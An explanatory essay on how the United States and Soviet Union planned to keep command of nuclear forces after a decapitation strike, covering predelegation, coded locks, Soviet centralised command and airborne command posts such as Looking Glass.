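# How the superpowers planned to command nuclear forces after losing their leaders, and whether AI could do the same job

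## Why losing the leadership could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War, roughly from the late 1940s to 1990, and both worked hard to build weapons that would survive a surprise attack. But the surviving weapons could be used only if someone with the legal right to order their use also survived, knew that an attack had happened, and could reach the crews.

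A decapitation strike is an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing the national leadership or cutting its links to the nuclear forces. The national leadership here means the people legally able to order nuclear use, such as the US president or the Soviet supreme commander, and their successors. A retaliatory strike is a nuclear strike that a country orders after enemy weapons have exploded.

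"Command and control" means everything that connects leaders to weapons: command posts, warning sensors, radio and telephone links, and the procedures for using them. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985) estimated that command and control received only about ten cents of every dollar the United States spent on its strategic forces, the weapons it would use in an all-out nuclear war. Carter, who later became US secretary of defense, thought the weapons were meaningless without it.

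### Weapons in many places, authority in few hands

The American nuclear arsenal began with only propeller-driven B-29 bombers. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, describes how the United States moved to jet bombers, then added land-based missiles and finally submarine-launched missiles. The Soviet Union built the same three forces but relied mainly on land-based missiles.

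Missiles, bombers and submarines each survive an attack differently. A missile in a hardened underground silo can launch within minutes of an order, but the silo cannot move, so an enemy who knows its position can aim at it. Bombers are easy targets on the runway, so on warning US crews would have taken off, flown north to set positions and circled there. Carter explains that they would have turned back if no order came. A submarine survives by hiding. It can wait for days and its crew needs no early warning, but seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, so it is the hardest of the three to reach with an order.

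The United States kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines because it feared a surprise attack on any one of them. In the mid-1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied how such an attack would affect the US bomber force. He found that the bombers sat on a handful of unprotected bases, that an attack on those bases would be hard to recognise, and that the force reacted too slowly to warning, as Edelman (2026) recounts in *The Three-Body Problem*. Silos and submarines made the enemy's task much harder. In the 1970s, missiles with several warheads each threatened the silos. By one calculation that Edelman cites, the Soviet Union would eventually have been able to destroy 95 percent of the US land-based missiles, but the submarines at sea would have remained.

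Authority to use nuclear weapons remained concentrated even as the weapons spread. President Harry Truman insisted that only the president could order an atomic attack, lest "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choose the moment, and kept the bombs with a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Civilian custody gave way as the arsenal grew and weapons went overseas, but the rule that the president decides held up better. Wainstein and colleagues found that, across 27 years, presidents were consistently determined to keep the decision for themselves and reluctant to grant predelegation, which is advance permission for named commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions if the leadership cannot be reached. Some presidents granted it anyway. Still, Washington and Moscow generally had thousands of weapons and very few people who could lawfully order their use.

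### A few targets instead of thousands

The chance that a country retaliates is roughly the chance that enough of its weapons survive multiplied by the chance that a valid order reaches them. Dispersing the weapons makes them more likely to survive, but it doesn't improve the chance that an order reaches them and may well reduce it, since silos, aircraft and submerged submarines have to be reached by different means. If the chance of an order getting through is close to zero, so is the chance of retaliation, however many submarines are at sea.

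An attacker could destroy the other side's command more easily than its weapons. The command targets are a capital, some headquarters and some large transmitters, mostly in publicly known positions, whereas destroying the weapons means hitting a thousand silos and finding submarines that nobody knows how to find. The political scientist John Steinbruner wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 1981, in a line that Edelman quotes, that decapitation was "probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war". The same weakness had been a concern in official US studies since the early 1960s, and by 1986 newspapers were covering it. The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* said that deterrence "depends on the message getting through", and that there was little reason to think it would.

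A command system is also fragile because its parts work in series, so it can fail even if the capital is never bombed. Carter illustrated this with an imaginary limited war in eight steps, beginning with the Soviet forces carrying out their attack and ending with a Soviet order to stand down. Each step had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. The American orders would then reach their forces about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), and the whole war would go as the strategists intended 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Carter picked the one-in-ten arbitrarily, so the exact results don't matter. But a sequence of fairly reliable steps is much less reliable than any single step, and an attacker can choose which step to disrupt.

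A decapitation strike was less tempting in practice than the sum suggests, because the attacker would have had to be almost certain that it would work. By Edelman's figures, an Ohio-class submarine, the type that the US Navy introduced in the 1980s, could carry 24 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or up to 192 warheads in total. A strike that left just one such submarine able to fire would have been a catastrophe for the country that ordered it. Carter raised a further objection to American officers who talked of attacking the Soviet leadership, asking who would be left to agree to stop if the leaders were dead.

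Neither objection removed the danger. A government that expected to be attacked within the hour, whatever it did, might still try to paralyse its enemy, even with a poor chance of success. Both sides had reason to fear such an attack. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that called for the ability to focus a first US response mainly on "military and control targets". Soviet planners therefore had real evidence of American interest in targeting their command posts.

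Fear of the strike was dangerous even if nobody ever attempted it. Leaders who believe they will lose their weapons, or their power to use them, in the first minutes of a war have a reason to decide quickly and on weak evidence. Ashton Carter describes this with the slogan "use 'em or lose 'em".

### Less warning, and the electromagnetic pulse

Two technical developments, one of them the missile, turned decapitation from a remote worry into a central one. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers, planned on needing 45 days to go to war. Wainstein and colleagues report that by the start of the 1960s it planned on needing 15 minutes.

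Bombers take hours to cross an ocean or the Arctic, and the United States built its warning system around that fact. In October 1953 it decided to build a line of radars along the northern edge of North America. It had nearly finished the line by 1960, but the radars were useless against intercontinental missiles, which had appeared in 1957. Many of the stations had closed by 1963.

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. A missile from a submarine off the American coast could arrive in about 10. In that time, sensors would have to detect the launch, officers would have to confirm it was real, and someone would have to find the president, explain the choices, take down a decision and send it out. The president could instead use the time to try to escape, but there was hardly time to do both.

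The difference between the two flight times matters as much as their shortness. Submarine missiles of that period were less accurate than land-based ones, good enough to hit a city or an airfield but not a silo. Carter expected them to explode on US territory some 10 to 20 minutes before the heavier strike by land-based missiles reached the silos. In that interval, the US missiles could have been intact while the people authorized to launch them were dead. Wainstein and colleagues noted the irony that missiles and better communications made a very quick response possible, while the same missiles made it doubtful that anyone would be there to order it.

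The other development was the discovery that a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics and communications over a wide area. According to Time's *Nuclear Weapons the Danger of EMP*, gamma rays from the weapon strike electrons in the surrounding air and drive them rapidly outwards. These moving electrons form electric currents. If the weapon explodes high enough, the currents run through the upper atmosphere and radiate like an enormous aerial, over frequencies that include most military radio. Power lines, cables and openings in equipment cases pick up the pulse, and the voltage surge can damage the equipment they lead to.

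The pulse is a weapon against command because it covers such a large area that an attacker does not need to aim accurately or find the president. It reaches everything in line of sight, and from 500 kilometres up the horizon is some 2,400 kilometres away. A burst at that height above the middle of the United States would reach nearly everything between the two oceans, which fits Carter's statement that one burst at several hundred kilometres could blanket the country.

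Carter wrote that complex equipment can fail in so many ways that even intensive analysis could not firmly predict the pulse's effects. Neither an attacker nor a defender could therefore be sure whether the defender's radios would still work. After five years of research, the pulse was still a "serious problem" for communications, radar and missiles, according to Senator Henry Jackson, a specialist on atomic weapons.

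### Always and never

A nuclear force's weapons must always work when the national leadership properly orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. If too few people can give the order, letting more people give it makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

The usual name for this is the "always/never dilemma". In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) credits the term to Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* came out in 1992, according to Duke University's *Political Science Faculty Database*. Sagan wrote that politicians had asked the US military to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after suffering a nuclear attack, and to do so without a single serious accident, accidental detonation or unauthorised use. He concluded that the commands had "been asked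 to do the impossible". "Always/never" later became the title of a documentary that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, completed in 2010.

The idea predates the phrase. In a 1985 article, Carter called the same pair positive control ("respond reliably to authentic orders") and negative control ("Do not shoot until told").

The two demands can conflict. Burr (2014), introducing the Sandia film for the National Security Archive, retells a story from Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In late 1960 Agnew visited an airbase where West German fighter-bombers stood ready with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young US soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier was not sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. The aircraft were ready for use, but this soldier was the main safeguard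 against the pilots launching a nuclear attack without authorization.

In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists warned that a fire could set off a battery inside a weapon and so arm it. They worried most about the bombs aboard aircraft on constant runway alert. The alert was meant to let the aircraft escape a surprise attack so that their bombs could still be used, but it also raised the risk of an accidental detonation.

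Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, judged that control of the most destructive US forces leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War. Blair was a critic of the system, and Burr notes that most of what Blair told the film-makers did not appear in the film.

Decapitation makes the dilemma most severe. Suppose a submarine crew loses all contact with its capital. If the rule is to hold fire, an enemy can disarm the submarine by cutting the link. If the rule is to attack, a broken transmitter can start a nuclear war. The second arrangement is called fail-deadly because losing control leads to attack, whereas a fail-safe system would do nothing. No rule is good in both cases, because the crew cannot tell from the silence whether an enemy or a fault caused it.

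### Five jobs and four ways out

Once the centre has gone, a country that still means to retaliate, and to do so only on a real order, has five jobs left:

1. Decide. Someone with the right to order nuclear use has to choose whether to strike, and at what.
2. Keep a command post alive. A leader in a bunker is helpless without staff, warning data, codes and radios.
3. Recognise the loss. People outside the capital have to tell a destroyed leadership from a failed telephone line.
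4. Transmit. The order has to get through to silos, bombers and submarines over whatever links still work. In the United States it takes the form of an emergency action message, a short coded order that tells the forces which plan to carry out.
5. Verify. Crews have to be able to recognise a real order and refuse everything else, and some weapons also need an unlock code, without which nobody can arm or launch them.

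The comparison of the two superpowers below is organized around these five jobs, because a country could do four of them well and still fail to retaliate, or retaliate by mistake, if it did the fifth badly.

Governments had four main ways to keep the loss of their leaders from disarming them. They could protect central command with deep bunkers, or with an airborne command post, an aircraft carrying a commander, staff and radios that could replace a destroyed headquarters. They could trust lower-ranking officers to act when communication from the leadership stopped. They could automate some of the work, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, a system for ordering a retaliatory strike after the leadership had been destroyed. Or they could launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads arrive.

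## Who could give the order, and who held the codes

The authority to order a nuclear strike and the ability to carry it out can belong to different people. A vice president who has succeeded a dead president has full authority, but can't use it from a bunker whose telephones no longer work. A pilot whose aircraft carries an unlocked bomb is able to drop it without having the authority to do so. A decapitation strike can leave both of them alive but unable to contact each other.

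American officials were already relying on this distinction when they moved nuclear weapons out of civilian custody. The armed forces' requests up to October 1954 would have given them control of about half the national stockpile, according to *Memorandum From Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House staff paper of 1961. In March 1956 the defense secretary asked President Dwight Eisenhower for faster transfers, because a practice alert the previous June had shown a risk of serious delays even without an attack. The Department of Defense (1956) assured him that handing over a weapon did not "in any way imply authority to use" it. But once the forces had the weapons, that authority was the main thing a commander still lacked.

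### Advance permission, 1956 to 1958

The first predelegation covered air defence, where waiting for the president made least sense. In 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian told Eisenhower that anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads would almost certainly bring down a slow-moving bomber. According to Edelman, the panel said such weapons needed "a doctrine of instant use" once officers had confirmed a hostile act. Eisenhower also thought the stakes were lower in air defence. According to the National Security Archive, the research institute that got many of these papers declassified, he regarded advance permission to hit military targets at some distance from civilians as "a very much less serious matter".

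He approved the air defence rules on 18 or 19 April 1956 (two official papers differ on the day). The rules applied over the United States and its territories and in the air defence zones off its coasts, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council. By the end of 1956, five senior commanders had received their orders.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a much broader authorization. Besides air attack, it covered attack from the sea on US territory, attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Retaliation from an ally's soil had to respect any agreement with that ally. The State Department had been willing to accept the retaliatory part. A week earlier, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, had advised Secretary of State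 John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of the Strategic Air Command, which he could use if a nuclear attack cut communication with the president.

The authorization had no effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. That took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept finding the drafts too loose. In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr 2001), although he accepted that a fast response might need more delegation. Dulles worried that the instructions would leak and that allies would then restrict the weapons or even expel US forces. To prevent a leak, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to see the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

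Lay's analysis shows how much depended on definitions. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that threatened the security of the United States or its major forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. A commander could assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also noticed that commanders could strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, and that with long-range weapons such defence might amount to retaliation.

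Eisenhower raised similar cases himself in December 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he asked whether the enemy had to use nuclear weapons first. His national security assistant, Gordon Gray, replied that any attack threatening to destroy US forces overseas would count. Eisenhower then asked whether a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect his other ships if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also cited the sinking of the USS Panay, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want officers to turn into a major war. Officials told him that the separate instructions to each commander would deal with such cases. He kept the letter for further study instead of approving it immediately.

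### What the 1959 instructions allowed

Eisenhower approved a version of the instructions in early 1959 and kept revising it until May 1960. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the wording must not amount to "giving license" to use the weapons. He wanted Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. They could act when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs' version for the bomber force. Each had to guard against taking up the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or whoever was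 lawfully acting in the president's place. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if the president and his successors were out of reach.

The instructions did not allow a nuclear response to minor incidents. An attack on US forces abroad qualified only if it involved "major" forces and was evidently intended to make the US forces militarily useless, but it did not have to be nuclear. If a conventional Soviet offensive had overrun the US Army in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this but thought it consistent with deterrence, and trusted that the Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

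McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules for Johnson in September 1964. By then they amounted to the following:

| Event | Must the commander try to reach the president first? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or missile submarines threatening the United States | No | The attackers, high in the air or at sea |
| A major attack on US forces abroad | Yes, as far as the survival of his command allowed | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory |
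| A Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Yes, as far as the survival of his command allowed | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of the Strategic Air Command |

Eisenhower insisted that a commander who lost touch with the president must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States before using nuclear weapons without the president's order, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). But a commander far from home might have no evidence of an attack except the loss of communications. For this case, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible link in advance and try them all. Only after he had established that communication was impossible could he "assume that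 an attack has occurred on the United States". He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

This is the weakest step in the published instructions. Trying every link protects against one broken cable, but not against a fault or storm that takes out several links at once. The surviving text is incomplete and a later version may have replaced it, so nobody outside the government can say whether the final orders required better evidence, such as a report of an explosion.

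### Renewal, succession and "Furtherance"

John F. Kennedy learned of the arrangement on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961) describes how General Andrew Goodpaster, an Eisenhower aide, showed him the emergency satchel and a book of "existing advance authorizations". Eleven days later Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that only the president should decide on a launch, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but fourteen months later he recommended renewing the instructions.

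Lyndon Johnson, who had become president on Kennedy's death, discussed the instructions with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964 and approved an updated version on 26 March. He understood it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. By then the instructions were code-named Furtherance.

Notes from the 4 March meeting show that the officials' understanding of who came next differed from the law. If commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would take charge, and if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands". There was no vice president in March 1964, and Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the law put the Speaker of the House of Representatives next in line. The officials were following a military chain of command that ran from the president to McNamara as secretary of defense, while the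 law of succession ran through Congress before it reached the cabinet. After a strike on Washington, a general acting in good faith could have heard from two people, each with a claim to be his lawful superior. From 1967, the 25th Amendment made a vacancy less likely by letting a president appoint a new vice president with the consent of Congress, but it didn't merge the two lines.

Johnson's main change came in October 1968, in his last months in office. Until then, Furtherance prescribed a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two countries was responsible. The response was "automatic" only in the sense that the commander's instructions gave him no smaller option, and no machine was involved.

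That is hard to reconcile with the 1959 instructions to the Strategic Air Command, which provided for retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible". The most likely explanation is that in 1960 the United States combined its nuclear war plans into one, which called for a massive attack on the whole communist bloc, including China. Later versions let a president spare individual countries, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly direct commanders to do so. Eisenhower had worked hard to define when a commander could act, but his wording did little to limit the scale of the attack that would follow.

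On 14 October 1968 Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended a change, and he approved it the next day. Commanders could now order a limited response against the country responsible, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old arrangement "dangerous". Under the implementing papers, the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the air defence command, and the Pacific and European commands could also pass on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable.

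Much of this history is still secret. Censors removed most of the 1964 instructions and of the 1968 revision before their release, including the revision's effective date. The released papers do not define a "limited response", and Burr found nothing to show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version. Parts of the 1959 text remain closed because, according to Burr, a Defense Department representative objected that they related to current war plans. Bruce Blair's research indicated that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. When the Los Angeles Times covered the first releases in 1998, in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the White House declined to comment, but other sources said some elements still existed.

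### How far down the authority went

Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, maintained that authority had spread much further than Eisenhower intended. In 1959 and 1960 he visited US command posts across the Pacific as part of a study for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there. Ellsberg (2009) wrote in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that Eisenhower had delegated authority to the theatre commanders in case communications failed, and that Felt had delegated it to his own subordinates on the same condition. The links from Washington to Hawaii and from Hawaii to the western Pacific each failed about once a day then.

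One of Ellsberg's examples was a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who had 12 aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. Ellsberg told reporters in 1977 that the major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China, according to Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*.

Declassified papers confirm the first part of Ellsberg's account, that presidents secretly gave theatre commanders authority. They also make it plausible that some commanders passed it on, since the 1957 authorization allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, such as the Seventh Fleet, but no lower. But in December 1958 Eisenhower opposed passing authority to officers at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. No released document shows that Felt delegated his authority or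 that anyone gave it to a major. In Ellsberg's own account, the major was describing what he believed he could do.

But that belief affected the risk of war nearly as much as a signed order would have. The major had bombs, aircraft and pilots, and only his own understanding of the rules held him back. A rule that only he and the president knew could not have protected anyone if he had misunderstood it.

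### Locks, keys and submarines

In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew, Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in NATO, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. In June 1962 he ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, to be built into the weapons based in Europe. Harold Agnew's visit to the German airbase had helped make the case for them.

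A permissive action link blocks the circuits that arm a weapon until someone enters the right code. Early models were electromechanical and used short codes. Later ones used up to twelve digits and shut down after several wrong attempts, so a thief could not try every combination. The lock makes the weapon useless to anyone without the code, including a thief, an allied pilot or an American colonel who believes that war has begun, but it does not check whether an order is lawful.

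The two-person rule is meant to stop anyone from acting alone. No one could have unsupervised access to a nuclear weapon or the means of launching it. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers had to check the order against sealed codes and turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second launch centre had to do the same before any missile would launch. The rule would hardly hinder retaliation after a decapitation strike, because both officers would already be at their posts. But it cannot stop people who agree with each other, and two officers who have lost contact with headquarters may well reach the same mistaken conclusion.

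The Strategic Air Command was slow to accept locks on its missiles because a lock might delay a launch. Blair later wrote that the command installed the locks in the early 1970s but for years kept the code set to eight zeros, which every crew knew, so the locks restrained nobody. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile.

American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from ashore until the 1990s. A captain who received a valid order could launch with what was already on board. The crews of the most survivable American weapons were therefore also the most able to act without permission. The Navy argued against requiring a code from ashore because a submerged crew might receive a brief launch order but miss the code, and an enemy could disarm the whole fleet by destroying whoever held the codes. Theft was also much less likely in mid-ocean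 than at an airfield in Europe. Instead, the Navy required several officers to authenticate the message and use separate keys, and the boat could not fire without the cooperation of many of its crew.

### Codes that die with the centre

Locks bring back the problem that predelegation was meant to solve. If only the capital has the codes, an attack on it leaves the surviving locked weapons unusable. Giving the codes to every base keeps those weapons usable, but the locks no longer stop people within the force from firing them without authorization.

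Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who holds the codes has a 30 percent chance of surviving the first strike and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of misusing them. With one holder, the codes survive 30 percent of the time. With ten holders in different places, at least one survives 97 percent of the time, but the yearly chance of misuse rises tenfold, to about 1 percent. If any two of the ten must act together, at least two survive 85 percent of the time, and the chance that two of them independently misuse the codes in the same year is about one in 22,000.

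The last arrangement seems to resolve the dilemma only if the holders work in different places and rely on different sources of warning. One weapon can kill ten holders who work in the same city, and two who see the same false warning may make the same mistake. After an attack, the survivors must also find each other over communication links that the attack has damaged.

The United States shared much of the control over its nuclear weapons. The satchel that follows the president, the "football", contains war plans and emergency documents, and the president carries a card of codes that prove his identity, but neither unlocks a weapon. The military held the unlock codes, and Blair's research indicated that they were kept at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters and by the generals in its airborne command posts. The president's monopoly on nuclear use depended on law and discipline. A few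 senior officers probably had both the codes and the communications to launch without him, and predelegation might also have given them the right.

### The Soviet choice

The Soviet Union kept both authority and codes at the centre. The evidence for this is much thinner than for the American side, and no Soviet equivalent of the Eisenhower papers is public. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a detailed chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenals, acknowledges that almost no information about the command system is available. The chapter relies mainly on Blair, who drew heavily on interviews with Soviet officers, and on Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system.

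On that evidence, a Soviet launch in the 1980s needed a sequence of steps:

1. Satellites detected enemy missiles and radars confirmed them, and the early-warning centre sent out a "missile attack" signal. If the satellites could not see the launch site, radar alone was enough, but operators applied stricter criteria.
2. The supreme commander, who was the top political leader, issued a preliminary command. This connected the links of the command system so that they could carry a launch order. In a crisis he could do this before any warning arrived.
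3. After advice from the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, he decided whether to strike and how.
4. The General Staff's central command post sent out the launch order. It carried a code to prove that it was genuine, a code for the chosen plan, and the release codes for the weapons.

The launch order probably could not go out without the preliminary command, and the supreme commander could not issue the order or the codes without the "missile attack" signal. If he wanted to strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to direct the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The arrangement guarded against a false decision at the top as well as disobedience lower down. The American president could order a launch without anyone's agreement or a prior warning signal.

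The Kazbek system connected the leaders. Its portable terminal, the Cheget, or Russian "nuclear briefcase", entered service in the mid-1980s. Ryabikhin (2019), a former Soviet Air Force officer, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that only the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have one. Command posts treat a launch as permitted when they receive the code from at least two terminals. Ryabikhin is describing present-day Russia, so the rule may have been different in Soviet times.

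Requiring two of the three holders to agree protects well against one reckless leader but poorly against decapitation. If each holder independently had the invented 30 percent chance of survival, at least two would survive only about 22 percent of the time, so relying on a single person would be safer. In practice the three men usually worked in or near Moscow, so one attack could have killed them all.

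Soviet submarines also depended on the centre, because relay stations were to send them the authorizing codes with the order, whereas an American captain needed only the order. A Soviet captain was therefore less able to start a war by himself, but more likely to be left with missiles he could not fire. According to the chapter on the Soviet arsenal, such a centralised system could have prevented any retaliation if the leaders and the central command post had been destroyed. Moscow's remedy was a network of reserve command centres and a permission that the supreme commander could give them in advance, which became part of Perimeter. That permission did not extend to officers in the field.

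### General Pliyev's unsigned order

The Soviet leadership once came close to American-style predelegation. In the summer of 1962 it sent about 40,000 troops to Cuba under General Issa Pliyev, with missiles that could reach American cities and Luna rockets, which were short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, shocked McNamara, who was attending, by saying that Pliyev had been free to fire the Lunas at an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow.

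The documents that came out later support only part of this. The General Staff drafted such an order, dated 8 September 1962, which would have let Pliyev decide for himself to use the Lunas if US forces were landing and he could not get instructions from the defence ministry. The chief of the General Staff, Marshal Matvei Zakharov, signed it, but the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, did not, and there is no evidence that it took effect. Gribkov also maintained that, before Pliyev left for Cuba, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given him the same permission in person. That claim rests on recollection, and no known document confirms it.

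Whatever Khrushchev had said in the summer, Moscow's orders were strict once the crisis began. On 22 October Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, he expressly forbade Pliyev to use any nuclear weapons, including the Lunas, without approval from Moscow.

Pliyev therefore had no authority to use the weapons when an invasion seemed most likely, but he probably could have used them. The Lunas in Cuba apparently had no coded locks, and Soviet officers on the island controlled their warheads. If American troops had landed and the radio link to Moscow had failed, the telegram of 27 October would have been the main thing keeping those officers from firing.

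## Command posts meant to survive an attack

A commander who has the authority and the codes still needs somewhere to work that the first strike will not destroy. A government can harden a headquarters, usually by burying it in rock, keep it moving so that it has left the target area when the missile arrives, or hide it. A bunker has room for hundreds of people and weeks of supplies, but it cannot move out of the way of a more accurate missile. A moving post has a better chance of avoiding the blast, but it has less space and cannot operate for as long. A hidden post is safe only until the enemy finds it.

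### Harden, move or hide

The United States first tried to protect its command posts by building underground. In 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up an alternate headquarters, partly underground, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. By 1963 it could withstand a blast of about 140 pounds per square inch (a few pounds will wreck a house), and its staff could work sealed inside for about 30 days. Engineers later raised the blast resistance to 400 pounds. Wainstein and colleagues judged even this insignificant against the weapons the Soviet Union had by then, and the site's location was not secret.

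In January 1962 Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, proposed a much deeper command centre, 3,000 to 4,000 feet down and close to the Pentagon, that could survive a direct hit. He suggested that McNamara might work there for a day every week or two, so that he might already be inside if a surprise attack came. The smallest version, for 50 people, would have cost $310 million to build, more than a third of the planned five-year budget for the whole national command system. The Joint Chiefs objected that it was too small for the staff they needed and doubted that its communications would survive. The White House did not approve it. A similar plan for the Strategic Air Command was dropped in 1963 after its estimated cost more than doubled.

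The Joint Chiefs' doubt about communications applies to any bunker, however deep, because its staff have to send signals through cables and aerials that an explosion can destroy.

The argument for mobile command posts was that ordering a retaliatory strike took few people and little equipment. The crew had only to decide whether to retaliate, choose a plan prepared in advance and send a short message. In 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which did analysis for the Pentagon, argued that an unprotected mobile post was more likely to survive than a hardened fixed one. It also wanted to connect the mobile posts to sensors that detected nuclear explosions, so that their crews would know when the fixed centres had been destroyed.

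The Navy offered ships as command posts. From 1963, the cruiser USS Northampton and a second ship, the USS Wright, took turns at sea in this role, and could eventually stay out for two months. But they had to remain in or near Chesapeake Bay so that the president could reach them from Washington. Most people, even in the Navy, thought that a vigilant enemy would track and destroy such slow ships. The Navy retired one in 1969 and the other soon after. The Army fitted out a train for trials.

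### Looking Glass

On 1 July 1960 the Strategic Air Command put five KC-135 tankers on alert as airborne command posts at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where it had its underground headquarters. Over the next seven months it ordered 42 take-offs without notice, and the crews took an average of 11.4 minutes to get airborne. Taking off in time still depended on warning of an attack, so on 3 February 1961 the command began keeping one aircraft in the air at all times. According to *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024), it did so without a break until 24 July 1990, more than 29 years later. The airborne command post's call sign was Looking Glass, because it mirrored the work of the headquarters below.

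An Air Force general commanded the aircraft, with a battle staff of nine that included communicators and operations controllers. Nearly all the qualified generals at headquarters took turns. At first the general on duty could raise the alert level, launch the bombers under orders to turn back unless told to continue, and relay an attack order from his superiors. He could take over the whole Strategic Air Command only if he could reach neither its headquarters nor those of its subordinate air forces, and only until he regained contact.

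In December 1964 new rules made the succession automatic if the aircraft both lost contact with the command's network and its crew observed a nuclear explosion over the headquarters. These rules required stronger evidence than the Atlantic commander's published instructions, under which the loss of every link was enough.

As acting commander, the general could ready the missiles and bombers for war. The 1964 rules let him send them to attack when he received a valid order from the Joint Chiefs. Any power to attack without such an order would have had to come from the commander's predelegated authority.

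One aircraft over the central United States could not reach everyone, because its most useful radios needed a clear line of sight. From an altitude of 9 kilometres the horizon is about 340 kilometres away, so two aircraft at that height can use these radios to reach each other only within about 680 kilometres. Offutt is some 1,600 kilometres from Washington, so relaying a signal between aircraft over the two places would take at least two more aircraft in between.

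The Strategic Air Command therefore built a fleet called the Post-Attack Command and Control System. From 1965 it had 14 command posts and 18 relay aircraft, all EC-135s, a version of the same tanker. In an emergency they had priority for take-off over the armed bombers, and they would have formed a communications chain from Washington to the missile fields. In peacetime, however, only Looking Glass was always in the air. Most of the others waited on the ground at 15 minutes' notice, so a surprise attack could have broken the chain even if the general aboard Looking Glass survived.

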